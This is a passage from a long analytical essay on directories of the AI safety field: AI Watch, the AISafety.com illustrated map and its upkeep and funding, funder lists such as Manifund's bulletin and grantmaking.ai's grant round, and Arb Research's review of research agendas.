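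The second condition makes some sense, since deleting a row does little for someone whose employer still has their name and photograph online. But most of the data comes from the kinds of sources the policy mentions, so most people can't get themselves removed until they have persuaded those sources to remove them.

The policy also doesn't account for the effect of gathering scattered facts in one place. A person's jobs may each be public on a different website, but few people would bother to find them all, and AI Watch lists them on one page. Contributors often link to archived copies of team pages, which stay online after an employer has deleted the original. Rice lists interns among the people still missing from the site and notes that most organizations don't name them on their team pages. Adding them would draw attention to names that employers had chosen not to list.

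Even after a successful request, the original information may remain available, because anyone can copy AI Watch's public-domain code and data, and the public repository normally keeps old versions of each file. Turchin's map raised less of a problem because the individuals he added had an important blog or field of research, so they were already somewhat public figures.

### How current AI Watch is

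AI Watch's home page is still dated June 2024, but changes to its repository continued into January 2026. Contributors reviewed the list for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in May 2025 and the list for the Harvard AI Safety Team that July. The public site gets new data only when someone runs a script on the server, and the home page shows the date of the latest change the server has loaded. AI Watch is still maintained, but the repository is a better source than the website for recent data.

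This is partly due to funding. Rice says the current funder pays mostly for updating entries for existing organizations and adding some new effective altruist ones, so the site gets no new features or design improvements. Many of the lists contributors reviewed in 2025 are for groups outside AI safety, such as animal charities.

Rice's inventory has larger gaps than he thought. He believed that it covered the main AI safety organizations and that the people still missing were mostly individual researchers, former staff and interns. But it lists Jan Leike at four organizations and not at OpenAI, where he worked on alignment from 2021 to 2024. The Foundational Research Institute, which one of Turchin's readers had wanted Turchin to reclassify, is still listed under its old name, though it became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020.

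The table of research agendas is even sparser. It has 15 agendas, and four of them list no people or organizations. One of the four is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Mallah put on his tree twice. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who led the 2016 paper on it, is elsewhere in the database, but the agenda's entry doesn't link to him. The interpretability entry lists only Olah.

Other databases have had the same trouble. *Database of orgs relevant to longtermist/x-risk work* (MichaelA, 2021) listed more than 130 organizations relevant to existential risk or to improving the long-term future. It recorded whether each was still active, which would have covered the merger that Turchin missed. MichaelA later admitted that he had been slow to update it and was collecting new organizations in a comment thread instead.

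## The illustrated map of organizations at AISafety.com

MichaelA fell behind on his database, and Rice's funder pays for little beyond updates to existing entries. The map at AISafety.com started with even less support, since its maker knew of no plan to maintain it. It now has paid staff and a schedule for checking its entries, so it is a fair test of how much paid staff and regular checks help.

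### aisafety.world and its sibling

The first version went online at aisafety.world in the spring of 2023 as the Map of AI Existential Safety. Someone known as plex started the project, and Hamish McDoodles drew the map. Nonlinear, a nonprofit that offers funding and coaching to people working on extinction risks, paid for it through a bounty.

The map covered research organizations, blogs and forums, podcasts, YouTube channels, training programs, career support and funders. A visitor could hover over an item for a short description or click it to visit its website. One reader of McDoodles's announcement, *aisafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*, learned of several groups from a list of alignment communities on one of the map's landmarks, the "Resource Rock". McDoodles then added the list to the announcement.

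A bounty pays for making a map but not for keeping it correct. When another reader asked how the project would get resources in future, McDoodles replied that he didn't know of any plans. Readers could comment on the public spreadsheet behind the map, fill in a form or write on Discord, a chat service. Alignment Ecosystem Development, a mostly volunteer group that builds online resources for AI safety, took over the job of acting on what they sent.

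In March 2024 McDoodles released a second map, for AI governance, at aigov.world, based on research by Damin Curtis. As with the first map, Nonlinear paid for it and readers sent in changes through a spreadsheet. One reader thought the map would soon need a section for grassroots advocacy groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for governments to pause AI development.

That was a good prediction, since the current map at AISafety.com has an area for advocacy, with PauseAI as its first entry. The comment was about a different map, and there's no sign that it led to this area being added, but it points to a weakness of drawn categories. To add a new kind of organization to a landscape, somebody has to find room for another territory and draw it, while a spreadsheet needs only a new label.

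Having two maps also meant that the entry for an organization working on both research and policy might need correcting in two spreadsheets. The current map covers governance along with the rest of the field. It has an entry for Rice's AI Watch but none for aigov.world.

### A hub for scattered lists

In 2023, the first map was one of several small sites with similar names. McDoodles pointed his readers to aisafety.training (a timeline of training programs), aisafety.video (a list of recordings), and aisafety.community (a list of groups). Each site was useful to people who knew about it, but a newcomer had to find all four separately.

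AISafety.com was meant to solve this as a "list-of-lists". Søren Elverlin, who founded a Danish AI safety group in 2016, bought the domain in 2017. He and a team of volunteers later used it for a site that brought together the map, communities, training programs and volunteer projects, all adapted from lists that Alignment Ecosystem Development already ran. The site took its job openings from 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice.

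The developers weren't sure that people would use it. In their launch announcement, they asked readers for a brutally honest estimate, as a percentage, of how likely they were to visit the site in the next year, and asked what would make a visit more likely.

### The second version

Robertson announced the second version of the map on April 15, 2025. Users of the original had convinced the team that it was useful enough to rebuild and that its organization, usability and visual design needed work.

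The new map is still a drawn landscape, now with 16 areas, one for each category. It also has a graveyard for discontinued projects, because the team thought people would get some value from seeing them. A graveyard would have been useful on Turchin's map for the Global Priorities Project. It can also save effort, since someone who plans to start a mentoring scheme can look for earlier schemes that closed and perhaps write to the people who ran them.

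Each of the searchable cards below the landscape has a name, a short description and at least one category. The card for MIRI, for example, describes it as the original technical research organization in AI safety, now focusing on policy and public outreach. Its categories are Governance, Advocacy and Conceptual research. Mallah had relied on MIRI's mathematical agendas for much of his 2017 tree, so a reader who knew the institute only from there would learn from the card that its focus has changed.

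Most of the descriptions are close to what an organization might write about itself, but a few are more pointed. OpenAI's card mentions that roughly half of its safety researchers left during 2024, and the card for Paul Christiano's blog praises the archive. The cards contain far less opinion than Turchin's map, so a visitor who wants to know whether a group does good work will have to ask someone.

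There were 312 cards on March 25, 2026. None has a graveyard category, so this total apparently leaves out discontinued projects. For each category, the table gives the number of cards that list it first, and then the number that list it at all.

| Area | Cards with this category first | All cards with this category | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training and education | 40 | 44 | BlueDot Impact |
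| Empirical research | 34 | 47 | Redwood Research |
| Funding | 33 | 36 | Survival and Flourishing Fund |
| Governance | 31 | 45 | GovAI |
| Research support | 25 | 27 | London Initiative for Safe AI |
| Conceptual research | 23 | 27 | Alignment Research Center |
| Blog | 20 | 20 | Planned Obsolescence |
| Strategy | 19 | 29 | Forethought |
| Advocacy | 16 | 23 | PauseAI |
| Resource | 15 | 15 | AI Watch |
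| Career support | 12 | 15 | 80,000 Hours Job Board |
| Video | 12 | 13 | Robert Miles |
| Capabilities research | 9 | 12 | OpenAI |
| Newsletter | 9 | 10 | Import AI |
| Forecasting | 8 | 9 | Metaculus |
| Podcast | 6 | 7 | Dwarkesh Podcast |

On the map, empirical research mostly means experiments on existing AI models. Conceptual research is more theoretical and includes the mathematics of how agents behave. Capabilities research aims to make AI systems more powerful. Research support includes shared offices, accounting help and free lodging.

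Of the categories on the map's 312 cards, training and education has the most entries if each card counts once, but empirical research has the most if every category on a card counts. The difference comes from organizations that do experiments alongside other work, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whose cards all list capabilities research first.

Neither column measures size. Google DeepMind has one card, and so does John Wentworth, an independent researcher. The 33 cards in the funding row include a forum post that analyzes where the money comes from and two of AISafety.com's own pages about funding and donating, so they don't represent 33 funders. The four media categories together come first on 47 cards, more than any single kind of research, but a newsletter costs much less to start than a laboratory.

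*Anki deck for learning the main AI safety orgs* presented flashcards for memorizing the first version of the map, which then had 167 active organizations, projects and programs. By March 2026, the total was nearly twice that. New organizations account for some of the increase, but the team may also have discovered older ones or listed more programs separately, and the two totals aren't enough to determine how much each contributed. The flashcards are now listed on the map under Resource.

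### Entries that belong in several areas

About one card in six has more than one category. Of these 51 cards, 37 have two categories, 12 have three and two have four. The AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for researchers, is one of the two with four. It counts as conceptual research, empirical research, governance and strategy.

A visitor can find the forum's card under any of the four, but the artist has to decide where it goes in the landscape.

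The Future of Life Institute's card lists the categories Advocacy, Governance and Funding. Robertson's announcement matches each category to an area of the map but doesn't cover where an entry with three categories is placed. The cards don't include map positions, so they can't be used to work out where the institute appears.

The order of the categories on an organization's card may indicate where it appears on the map. Anthropic's card lists capabilities research before empirical research, while the card for EleutherAI, an open-source research group, lists them in the opposite order, so the categories aren't automatically alphabetized. Somebody probably chose a main activity for each organization, listed it first, and used it to place the organization on the map. If so, the Future of Life Institute is in the advocacy area, and a visitor who explores only governance won't find it.

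The team also handles organizations that do several things by giving some of their programs their own entries. The Future of Life Institute's fellowships have a card under Funding, and its podcast has one under Podcast. The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict and cooperation involving advanced AI, also has three cards, one each for the organization, its grant fund and its summer fellowship. A visitor looking for a fellowship can therefore find it among the training programs without knowing who runs it.

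Separate entries make the map more useful for browsing but make the organizations harder to count. The number of organizations is well below 312, because several have two or three cards. 80,000 Hours has cards for its job board, its article on AI, its podcast and a video channel it produces, but none for the organization itself.

AISafety.com has six cards under its own name, one for the site and five for its pages. That isn't unreasonable, since these pages are among the more useful things for a newcomer to find. But the team decides whether its own work deserves an entry, and an outside group with six web pages probably wouldn't get six cards.

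### The inclusion rule

The makers did publish a rule for the first map. According to *AI Safety World*, a page of criteria that also embeds aisafety.world, an entry has to pass all of these tests:

- Reducing existential risk from AI is one of its goals.
- It has already produced something toward that goal, such as a research paper, a media publication or a piece of infrastructure.
- It is still active, and the makers expect it to produce more.

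To pass the first test, an organization must have the goal of reducing the risk of a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction, so an interest in AI safety isn't enough. A company that only works on making chatbots less rude would fail, even if its work is worthwhile. The word "goal" is open to interpretation, so a large think tank with one project aimed at this risk might pass or fail, depending on whether the map's makers consider the project or the whole institution.

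The second test is meant to keep out groups that have only a website and plans. It would be hard on new training programs, which need applicants before they can produce graduates and can't easily attract them if nobody can find the program. The makers allow exceptions for new projects that focus explicitly on existential risk from AI, if the team has a good record of getting things done. They mention training programs in particular, because early visibility helps these programs and their first output is often large.

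This exception is sensible, but it favors people the makers already know or can easily look up. If a former employee of a well-known institute and a teacher in a country with no AI safety groups submit equally good programs, the makers will recognize only the former employee's record. The teacher's program may have to complete a whole course before it appears on the map.

Individuals usually appear as part of their organization or research agenda. Owain Evans, for example, has no card but is mentioned in the description of TruthfulAI, the nonprofit he leads. The makers say they hadn't decided how notable someone must be to have a separate entry, and that an organization's entry may later replace a person's. In March 2026 the map had separate cards for a few people, including Wentworth and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the MIT professor behind cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. Hadfield-Menell's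 research group also has a card, but it hasn't replaced his.

Under the last part of the rule, an organization that does almost nothing except run a training program or a media channel gets one entry, but it can have two if its other activities are notable. For example, GovAI has one card under Governance for its AI governance research and one under Training and education for its three-month fellowship. ML4Good, which runs short training camps, has a single card.

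It isn't clear whether the rule still applies. The page is undated and refers only to the old site, and *Map of AI Safety v2* doesn't repeat or replace the criteria. The cards are consistent with much of the rule, including its treatment of double listings, but some entries look like poor fits, such as xAI and DeepSeek, whose only category is capabilities research. The rule is probably still a good guide to what the team has in mind, but a group left off the map would do better to ask the team than to argue from the rule.

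### Keeping it up to date

The team updates the site's lists as it hears about changes. It later added a minimum schedule of sweeps, which are planned checks of every entry in a database, to catch changes that nobody reports.

| List | Planned checks |
|---|---|
| Events and training | New events twice a week; missing dates and changed deadlines every two weeks |
| Funders | Whether applications are open every two weeks; sweep every three months |
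| Map | Broken links every month; sweep every three months |
| Courses | Sweep every three months |
| Advisors | Sweep every three months |
| Communities | Sweep every three months; possibly a request to organizers every six months |
| Volunteer projects | Sweep every three months; request to owners of active projects every six months |
| Donation guide | Broken links every three months; full review every six months |
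| Jobs | Automatic updates from 80,000 Hours |

The intervals roughly follow how quickly each kind of information goes out of date. An event listing is useless once the event has passed, but an institute founded ten years ago will probably still exist next month.

The monthly link check takes little effort, and it will find organizations that have shut down their websites. But many projects end without shutting down theirs. The founders take other jobs and the blog posts stop, but the site stays online because somebody paid for the domain several years ahead. The link check can't detect this, so the person doing the quarterly sweep has to notice that the project has been inactive for a while.

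For volunteer projects, the team also plans to ask the owners directly. It has no such plan for the map, understandably, since emailing 300 organizations twice a year would be a lot of work and many wouldn't answer. The map's checks therefore depend on public information, which can be out of date. For example, a research group that has lost its funding and will close in June may well update its website last.

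Readers can suggest additions through a "Suggest listing" button on each list and send corrections through a form. Four days after the second version came out, a reader publicly asked whether the team had deliberately left out Tarbell, a center that trains and funds journalists who cover AI. Robertson replied within 18 hours that it was an oversight and that he had added it.

Tarbell was already on the site's list of funders, so the team had heard of it when they left it off the other list. Compilers usually omit organizations because they don't know about them. This kind of mistake should be easy to find by comparing the lists, but a reader found this one before the team did.

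It was also an easy test for the feedback system, because the announcement was new and Robertson was answering comments. Most suggestions presumably arrive through the forms, where nobody outside the team can see how many there are or how long the team takes to handle them. Readers of the old map commented on a public spreadsheet, so anyone could see what others had reported. The new map's data is in Airtable, an online database service, and at launch the team was only considering linking to it.

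The lists were current and each page had a "Last updated" date, but the date was in such an odd place that even regular visitors could easily miss it. One reader was about to suggest adding a date when they noticed it by accident. After that reader complained, the team moved it to just below the title.

The map page was dated March 7, 2026, and later March 25, so someone worked on it at least twice that month. This suggests that the map as a whole is maintained, but it's weaker evidence that any single entry is current, because a change to one entry presumably updates the date for all 312.

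### Staff and money

The hub began on what its developers called a shoestring budget. Volunteers did most of the work, and Elverlin paid the costs himself. The launch announcement says the project didn't accept donations. It credits Elverlin as owner, along with a designer, a lead developer, Robertson for testing and resources, and 18 other volunteers.

At some other point the team took a different view, and Alignment Ecosystem Development's *AISafety.com Fundraiser* asked the public to help pay for design, content and development. A saved copy of the page shows that the fundraiser had raised $0 toward its next milestone of $100. The copy may date from the fundraiser's first days, but small public donations evidently didn't get the site established.

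Its funding now comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a grantmaker for projects concerned with humanity's long-term survival. A draft of the site's *About us* page puts the grant at about $100,000 a year. The grant covers one full-time and one part-time salary (1.25 positions in total), plus costs such as web hosting. More than 30 volunteers also contribute. The draft still has filler text in place of plex's biography, so the figures could change before the team publishes it, but the team is unlikely to have invented its own budget.

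The $100,000 grant is modest for a site with ten kinds of resources, including the map. It also comes from a single source. If the fund stopped funding the site, the site would have to find another donor or go back to relying on Elverlin and the volunteers.

The volunteers might not be able to take over the checking. According to the draft, they usually join for a particular project in development, design or user research. *Volunteer projects*, the site's list of openings, includes requests from Robertson for help with user research, testing, promotion, search rankings and programming. Checking 312 cards every three months is a different kind of work, repetitive and never finished, and it probably falls mainly to paid staff.

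The site also has a small conflict of interest, because it advises people on where to apply for grants and is paid for by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A draft of the homepage, *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem*, singles out only this funder, recommending it as the best choice for medium to large projects. The draft doesn't mention beside the recommendation that the fund supports the site.

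The recommendation may well be right. The fund's card on the map describes it as the second-largest funder in AI safety, and a team with no connection to it might have made the same choice. On the general worry about independence, the draft of *About us* says that the two paid members decide only by what they believe will have the greatest impact, and that this has proven to be "totally aligned" with the funders' goals. That is reassuring about relations with the funder, but it isn't evidence of independence, which would only become visible if the members' judgment and the funders' goals conflicted. A one-sentence disclosure next to the recommendation would be easy to add.

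### Who uses it

The team describes the first map as a popular reference tool in the community but gives no visitor numbers to support this. Most of the other evidence comes from comments under announcements, where people who like a project are more likely to write.

The best of these comments came from AI Safety Quest, a volunteer organization that holds calls with people who want to contribute and points them to resources. One of its members wrote that AISafety.com was the resource its guides shared most often, and that they could build about a third of their calls around a tour of the site. This is better evidence than general praise because the guides spend their time with newcomers and have many other links to choose from. But the comment is about the whole site, and the guides may be sharing the courses and communities while rarely opening the map.

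The team's own user research found that many regular users of AISafety.com knew only one or two of its ten resource pages, though they often found the others useful when shown them. The team didn't report how many people it asked or which pages they knew, so it's unclear whether they knew about the map.

The developers built AISafety.com because useful lists were scattered across the web and people couldn't find them. After the lists were in one place, regular visitors still didn't find them. Someone who bookmarks the page of training programs will go straight there every time and has no reason to look around.

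The team responded by redesigning the site, admitting that the old version had more or less thrown resources at visitors. It made the pages more prominent in the navigation and considered adding a chatbot to direct people to what they need. On the draft homepage from spring 2026, the map comes second, after events and training programs. The team hasn't published any research on whether visitors now find more of the pages.

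One reader of the second version's announcement said the map at least looked cool, but he didn't know whether it was useful. He preferred the site's plain donation guide and made a small donation after reading it. Others called the map awesome, beautifully presented and a helpful typology.

One skeptic's account is weak evidence, but he described something he had done as a result of visiting the site, and the people who praised the map didn't. A drawn landscape plausibly gives newcomers a sense of how large and varied the field is. It's harder to know whether it leads them to a job or a course they wouldn't otherwise have found. The team could learn something about this by comparing how often visitors click through to an organization from the drawing and from the cards below it.

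### The map of local groups

AISafety.com's communities page has a geographic map of in-person groups. The team hoped it would help newcomers find their nearest group and that established members would use it when traveling.

Somebody moving to Zurich can find groups there by looking at the city on the map. The list below the map is still necessary because it includes online groups and because the map can fail to load. One early visitor saw only an error message instead of the map, probably because of his browser.

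The cards for communities also contain some facts that the cards for organizations lack. A draft of the page, *In-person AI safety communities*, grades each group's activity from "very active" to "inactive" and states whether AI safety is its main focus or only part of it. PEAKS, a shared office in Zurich, is on both maps. Its community card lists it as very active with a partial focus on AI safety, while its card on the illustrated map mentions that it also serves effective altruists but doesn't grade its activity.

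Grades like these would suit the illustrated map too. It places each organization either on the landscape or in the graveyard, but many projects spend years between active and defunct. The communities page handles this better. It still lists plex's invitation-only chat group for people who build the field's infrastructure, and marks it as inactive.

Pins also have limits. The European Network for AI Safety covers a continent and a Spanish-language group has members around the world, but both are labeled "local". Each has to be pinned to a single city, if it is on the map at all. Many of the other groups belong to universities, so the nearest pin may be a student club.

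## Directories of funders

Grant applicants need to know whether a funder is accepting applications now, whether it supports people like them, how much it gives and how long it takes to decide. A newcomer can usually wait a month to join a local group listed on AISafety.com, but a grant round may close within days. The size of the grants matters too, since a fund that gives $2 million grants to institutes won't help a student who needs $10,000 by June.

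Donors want to know who already gives, how much and to whom, partly to avoid paying for something another donor would have funded anyway. Those who would rather give to a fund than pick projects themselves need to know which funds take outside money.

Three directories cover parts of this. AISafety.com lists funders, Manifund estimates how much each one gives, and grantmaking.ai lists projects that want money.

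### AISafety.com's funder list

According to *AISafety.com resources for AI safety*, the site's team adapted its funder list from the Future Funding List, which Alignment Ecosystem Development maintained.

On March 19, 2026, *Funding* had 61 entries, including grantmaking funds, fellowships, startup incubators and venture capital firms. Each entry has a type, a status and a description of a sentence or two. Twenty-six were accepting applications, 24 of them on a rolling basis. The other two had closing dates, and both were programs of Schmidt Sciences, a foundation that mostly supports academic research. Seven of the 26 were venture capital investors, which are little help to someone who doesn't plan to start a company, though two of the seven also counted as funds.

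The directory has no field for grant size, so visitors can't sort by it. Some descriptions mention a size, such as the $1,000 to $20,000 that Tarbell gives for journalism about AI.

The team checks every two weeks whether each funder is open, so the status should rarely be far out of date. But "no" can mean that a fund is between rounds, that a funder mostly finds its own grantees, as Longview Philanthropy does, or that it no longer operates, as with GiveWiki, a platform for funding applications. An applicant could sensibly wait for a fund between rounds to reopen, but not for GiveWiki.

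"Yes" is just as broad. The list described Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, as accepting applications on a rolling basis. In November, Manifund noted that anyone may email Macroscopic a proposal, but that it finds most of its grantees itself and doesn't respond to most proposals. Macroscopic may have changed its practice in between, but more likely both descriptions were accurate and "accepting" overstated how open it was to applications.

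### Should a directory publish approval rates?

One reader asked Robertson to add the share of applications each funder had approved in the past year. The reader thought that most people considering a move into safety research worry a lot about whether anyone will fund them, and that this figure, updated yearly, would give them much of the answer.

Robertson put the idea in the team's feedback database, but wondered whether a rate lower than people expected would discourage them. The reader replied that they had talked to a fair number of people, often software engineers with financial responsibilities, who wanted to contribute but didn't feel safe making the move without some idea of their chances. The reader couldn't remember anyone who was overconfident about getting funded, but admitted their sample was idiosyncratic. Robertson recorded this too, but the list still had no approval rates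 in March 2026.

Robertson's worry is reasonable, but it matters more for some decisions than for others. BlueDot Impact, a training organization that also makes grants, estimates that its shortest application takes about 15 minutes. Someone with a 5 percent chance of getting a grant should probably still apply. An engineer who is thinking of resigning before she applies has a much greater need to know that her chance is 5 percent, and she is better off if knowing it discourages her from resigning.

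A bigger problem with approval rates is deciding which applications to count. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which also funds AISafety.com, makes small, fast awards called Speculation Grants outside its main rounds. A Speculation Grant guarantees an applicant a place in the round, and SFF says that over 95 percent of the applications it evaluated in past rounds had received one. That figure mostly describes people who had already passed the first test, so it doesn't show the odds of getting a Speculation Grant. A funder that invites most of its applicants would also have a high approval rate, but that rate wouldn't help an uninvited applicant estimate their chances.

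The reader's proposal still seems worth trying for funders with open applications. Publishing the number of applications received alongside the number funded would avoid most of the confusion.

### Manifund's bulletin

Manifund runs a website where people post projects publicly and donors fund the ones they like. Its AI Safety Funder Bulletin profiles 13 funders and summarizes them in a table. For each funder, the table lists the dollars donated and the number of grants made in 2025, the dollars expected in 2026, and the number of staff. Check marks in three more columns show which funders take general applications, have open requests for proposals (invitations to apply for money on a set subject), or accept donations.

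These are five of the larger funders in the edition of November 1, 2026.

| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis for the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | A post by Luke Muehlhauser |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million | Manifund's estimate, from plans the foundation announced in June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | A hiring page that Longview has since taken down |
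| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A stated maximum for all its focus areas |
| SFF | $35 million | $64 million | Published results of its main 2026 round |

The SFF figure is the most reliable because the fund has published its 115 recommended grants. Even so, SFF lowered the total by about $1.4 million in the two weeks after announcing it. The OpenAI Foundation's figure is much less reliable. The foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June that it was finalizing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI, but by November it hadn't published a list of them.

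Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest funder, so errors in its row matter most. Manifund got the $409 million by adding two of Coefficient's public grant lists, one for AI ($324.3 million) and one for other opportunities in global catastrophic risk ($85 million). Coefficient said it committed $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building the field, which is more than the first list's total but less than the combined total. It is unclear which figure best matches what a reader would call AI safety.

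The two public lists leave out private grants, and Manifund's compiler doesn't know how much those total. They also omit some grants that Coefficient has announced. One of these, a July 2026 grant to an organization called Resolution, was for $160 million, more than half of the roughly $287 million that the lists showed for 2026 when the compiler checked them.

The table lists $1 billion as Coefficient's expected giving to AI safety in 2026, but in Coefficient's profile, Manifund describes the money as being for catastrophic risks, which include pandemics as well as AI. Macroscopic's $100 million likewise covers all its focus areas, and it also gives to animal welfare. Both figures are probably upper limits on the funders' AI safety giving.

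Changes between editions can mislead as well. In the summer, Manifund expected Longview to give $350 million in 2026. The compiler had doubled the increase in a running total on Longview's website over the first half of the year. By November the estimate was $200 million, based on the old hiring page. Anyone comparing the two editions might think Longview had cut its plans by over 40 percent, but the estimate fell because Manifund switched sources.

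Manifund revised the count of its own grants in 2025, from 234 in the summer to 144 in November. The later figure is the number of distinct projects that received money. The earlier one may have included the same project once for each donor who backed it, which would explain the difference.

Readers can't check some of the figures. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund pools money from several donors and has about one member of staff. Manifund expects it to give $40 million in 2026, citing "private communications". Trace, a larger database of grants that Manifund launched in August, lists $25 million for the same fund and year, most of which is a lump estimate. The estimate from private communications may well be more accurate, but readers can't confirm that.

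The compiler is open about most of this. The notes explain where nearly every number came from, and the introduction warns that many are best guesses and that some money appears in two rows, for example when one funder gives to another. A section headed "Not included" covers about a dozen other funders, such as Nvidia, which promised five years of computing time, which it valued at $250 million, for research in Britain on the safety and security of AI agents.

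### How much of the money is open to applicants

Manifund's expected figures for 2026 total about $1.85 billion. Six of the 13 funders have a check mark for general applications, and they account for about $142 million of it, or 8 percent.

This calculation is rough because some money is counted twice. It also leaves out Coefficient's requests for proposals and a general application that one of its teams accepts, so the true share is higher. But the largest funders mostly seek out grantees themselves, so an applicant who works through every open entry on AISafety.com's list will reach only a small part of the field's money, even if the list is current. To reach the rest, she needs grantmakers to hear of her work, and a directory of funders can do little to help with that.

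### A directory of projects

grantmaking.ai starts from the other side and lists people and projects that want money. Brooks (2026), in *We’re building grantmaking.ai*, announced it on April 24 as "Crunchbase meets GiveWell for AI safety." Crunchbase is a database of companies and their investors, and GiveWell recommends charities. The site was to have a public profile for every organization, researcher and project working on existential risk from AI. The team would fill in the profiles from public sources, and their owners could then take them over and add facts that outsiders can't find, such as how many months of money they have left.

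Reviewers would publish their favorite projects with reasons, and anyone could comment or endorse. Brooks hoped that a new donor with $500,000 could use the site to quickly find 15 projects that several trusted people liked and that still needed money.

The argument for building it is that funders each do the same research on the field separately. Each one has to find out who is working on what, whether they are any good, and whether they still need money, which often takes an email. Experienced grantmakers share their opinions only in private conversations. Applicants answer the same questions on five slightly different forms. Brooks thought established funders would handle large grants and familiar grantees well but overlook small projects.

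This is convincing for facts but less so for opinions. If ten funders each email a research group to ask how long its money will last, nine of those emails are unnecessary. But ten funders who judge a project separately may catch mistakes that one would miss, and they lose some of that protection if they all read the same review first.

Brooks also expected new donors, including employees of AI companies, to give billions of dollars. When the bulletin first came out that summer, Manifund observed that the big funders, apart from the OpenAI Foundation, had been in the field for a long time. AI's growing prominence hadn't yet brought in much money from newly convinced people. The donors whom grantmaking.ai most wanted to serve were still scarce when it opened, though the forecast could still prove right.

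### The million-dollar round

To test the site and fill it with projects, the team ran a $1 million grant round with awards of $5,000 to $50,000. Anton Makiievskyi, a donor who had started the project, funded the round, and Manifund handled the payments. The three initial reviewers were already giving out money through Manifund. Applications were mostly public, though applicants could keep some sensitive details private. The team set aside $100,000 for the best commenters to give away, to encourage outsiders to take part.

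One reader of the launch post wondered whether a public process would lead to better decisions or just more transparent ones. They worried that reviewers would anchor on the first few comments or on names they recognized, and suggested collecting each reviewer's opinion privately, publishing the discussion, and then seeing who had changed their mind. The team replied that it had considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another but decided against it for this round.

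It would have been better to hide the scores until every reviewer had voted. Three favorable reviews give a donor three pieces of evidence if the reviewers can't see each other's scores, but they may amount to little more than one if the second and third reviewers have read the first one's praise. Hiding the scores would have taken little effort, and the reviews could still have become public afterward.

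The round closed in July. According to Manifund, the team received 581 applications and screened out 143. Reviewers endorsed 91, and 33 projects shared the whole $1 million, an average of $30,303 each. About 5.7 percent of applications received funding. Robertson's reader had wanted this kind of figure for every funder.

It also shows how much an approval rate depends on the budget. At least 58 of the 91 projects that reviewers endorsed got nothing from the round, and with grants of this size, $1 million could fund only 33 projects, however good the others were. Before the round, someone replying to a volunteer under the launch post said that there seemed to be more money than great applicants. The reviewers may have thought many of the 91 were merely good, but an applicant who had quit a job because of that comment would have taken a large risk.

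The team had hoped to distribute about $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on August 14, it said it had many ideas but needed time to settle its plans, and by November 1 it hadn't announced a second round. This doesn't show whether the public reviews picked better projects than private reviews would have. Grantees have to publish brief quarterly updates, which may eventually provide some evidence.

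### Which directory suits whom

Manifund's bulletin is probably the best place to start for a researcher who wants $30,000 to leave her job and work on safety for six months, because many of its profiles include typical amounts and waiting times. BlueDot's career transition grants generally start at $20,000, and decisions take 12 days on average. The Transformative AI Fund typically gives $10,000 to $150,000 and aims to answer in six to eight weeks, although delays are possible, according to its form. It replaced the Long-Term Future Fund, which closed in August. AISafety.com's list had shown that fund as open in March.

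AISafety.com's list is better for people with less common needs. A journalist can find two funders for reporting on technology, and a law student can find paid research on AI policy. The bulletin profiles none of these. The site also has a newsletter, which Robertson announced in January 2026 in *New AI safety funding newsletter*, so applicants don't have to check the list themselves.

The bulletin is also useful to donors because it often states how much money they need before a funder will be interested. Coefficient looks for people who give more than $250,000 a year, and Longview's advisory service is for those giving at least $1 million. Lightcone Commons, which runs shared grant rounds for several donors, asks that donors have a reasonable chance of giving $50,000 in the next round. A donor with $2,000 falls below all three thresholds but can give to a project on Manifund's own site.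 AISafety.com keeps its advice for donors in a separate guide.

grantmaking.ai is the only one of the three that shows donors what they could pay for. It may also spare applicants some repetition, because Lightcone Commons imports applications from it. But its most useful fact, whether a project still needs money, goes out of date the day another funder says yes. The team asked applicants to update their pages if they got money elsewhere, but only while the round lasted. A donor who finds a promising project there in November may still have to send the email that the site was meant to make unnecessary.

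## Maps of research agendas built from papers and posts

A donor who finds a promising research group in a directory still won't know how its work relates to that of other groups, or whether somebody already tried the same idea and gave up. To show this, a compiler has to work out which papers and forum posts belong to the same research agenda. Some compilers read and sort the texts themselves, while others use an algorithm to compare the texts and compute each one's position on the map.

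Arb Research's yearly review, a very long forum post, is the main hand-sorted map of research agendas. Ozzie Gooen and the research group QURI built a website where readers can browse the same agendas by category. Arb's team calls the review shallow because they aren't specialists in most of the subjects and spent only about two hours on each entry.

### From 3,300 links to 70 agendas

The third edition covers technical work on the safety of AGI from November 30, 2024, to November 30, 2025, with a few exceptions. It leaves out policy, strategy and misuse. According to *Methodology*, the team searched these sources:

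- Papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post their work, with "AI alignment," "AI safety" or "steerability" in the title or abstract
- All papers by about 120 AI safety researchers
- All posts on the AI Alignment Forum, and all LessWrong posts under "AI"
- Four people's collections of links
- A year of Twitter, searched ad hoc, and several conference and workshop pages

A search for the word "alignment" also turned up papers about indexing sequences, which the team had to filter out.

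The team collected the first 300 or so links by hand and then wrote software to collect the rest. A language model extracted details from each link, discarded those that looked irrelevant, and proposed an agenda for the others. It missed things in systematic ways, so the team manually reclassified all the links that had passed the filter, and added many more.

The manual pass fixed wrong classifications more reliably than wrong rejections, because it covered only links that the filter had kept. If the model discarded a relevant paper, somebody had to find it another way. The team describes the filter as conservative, presumably meaning that it kept doubtful links.

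The team reports collecting "2000+" links and including about 700 of them in the review, but elsewhere it gives over 3,000 links, or 3,300 candidates, and about 800 in the finished list. The team therefore kept between 21 and 40 percent, depending on which totals are used.

The finished list had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in this edition. The team says that it searched harder this time and that the field has grown. It estimates that the field grows by around 20 percent a year, which would have brought the list to only 360 links, so most of the increase probably came from searching harder.

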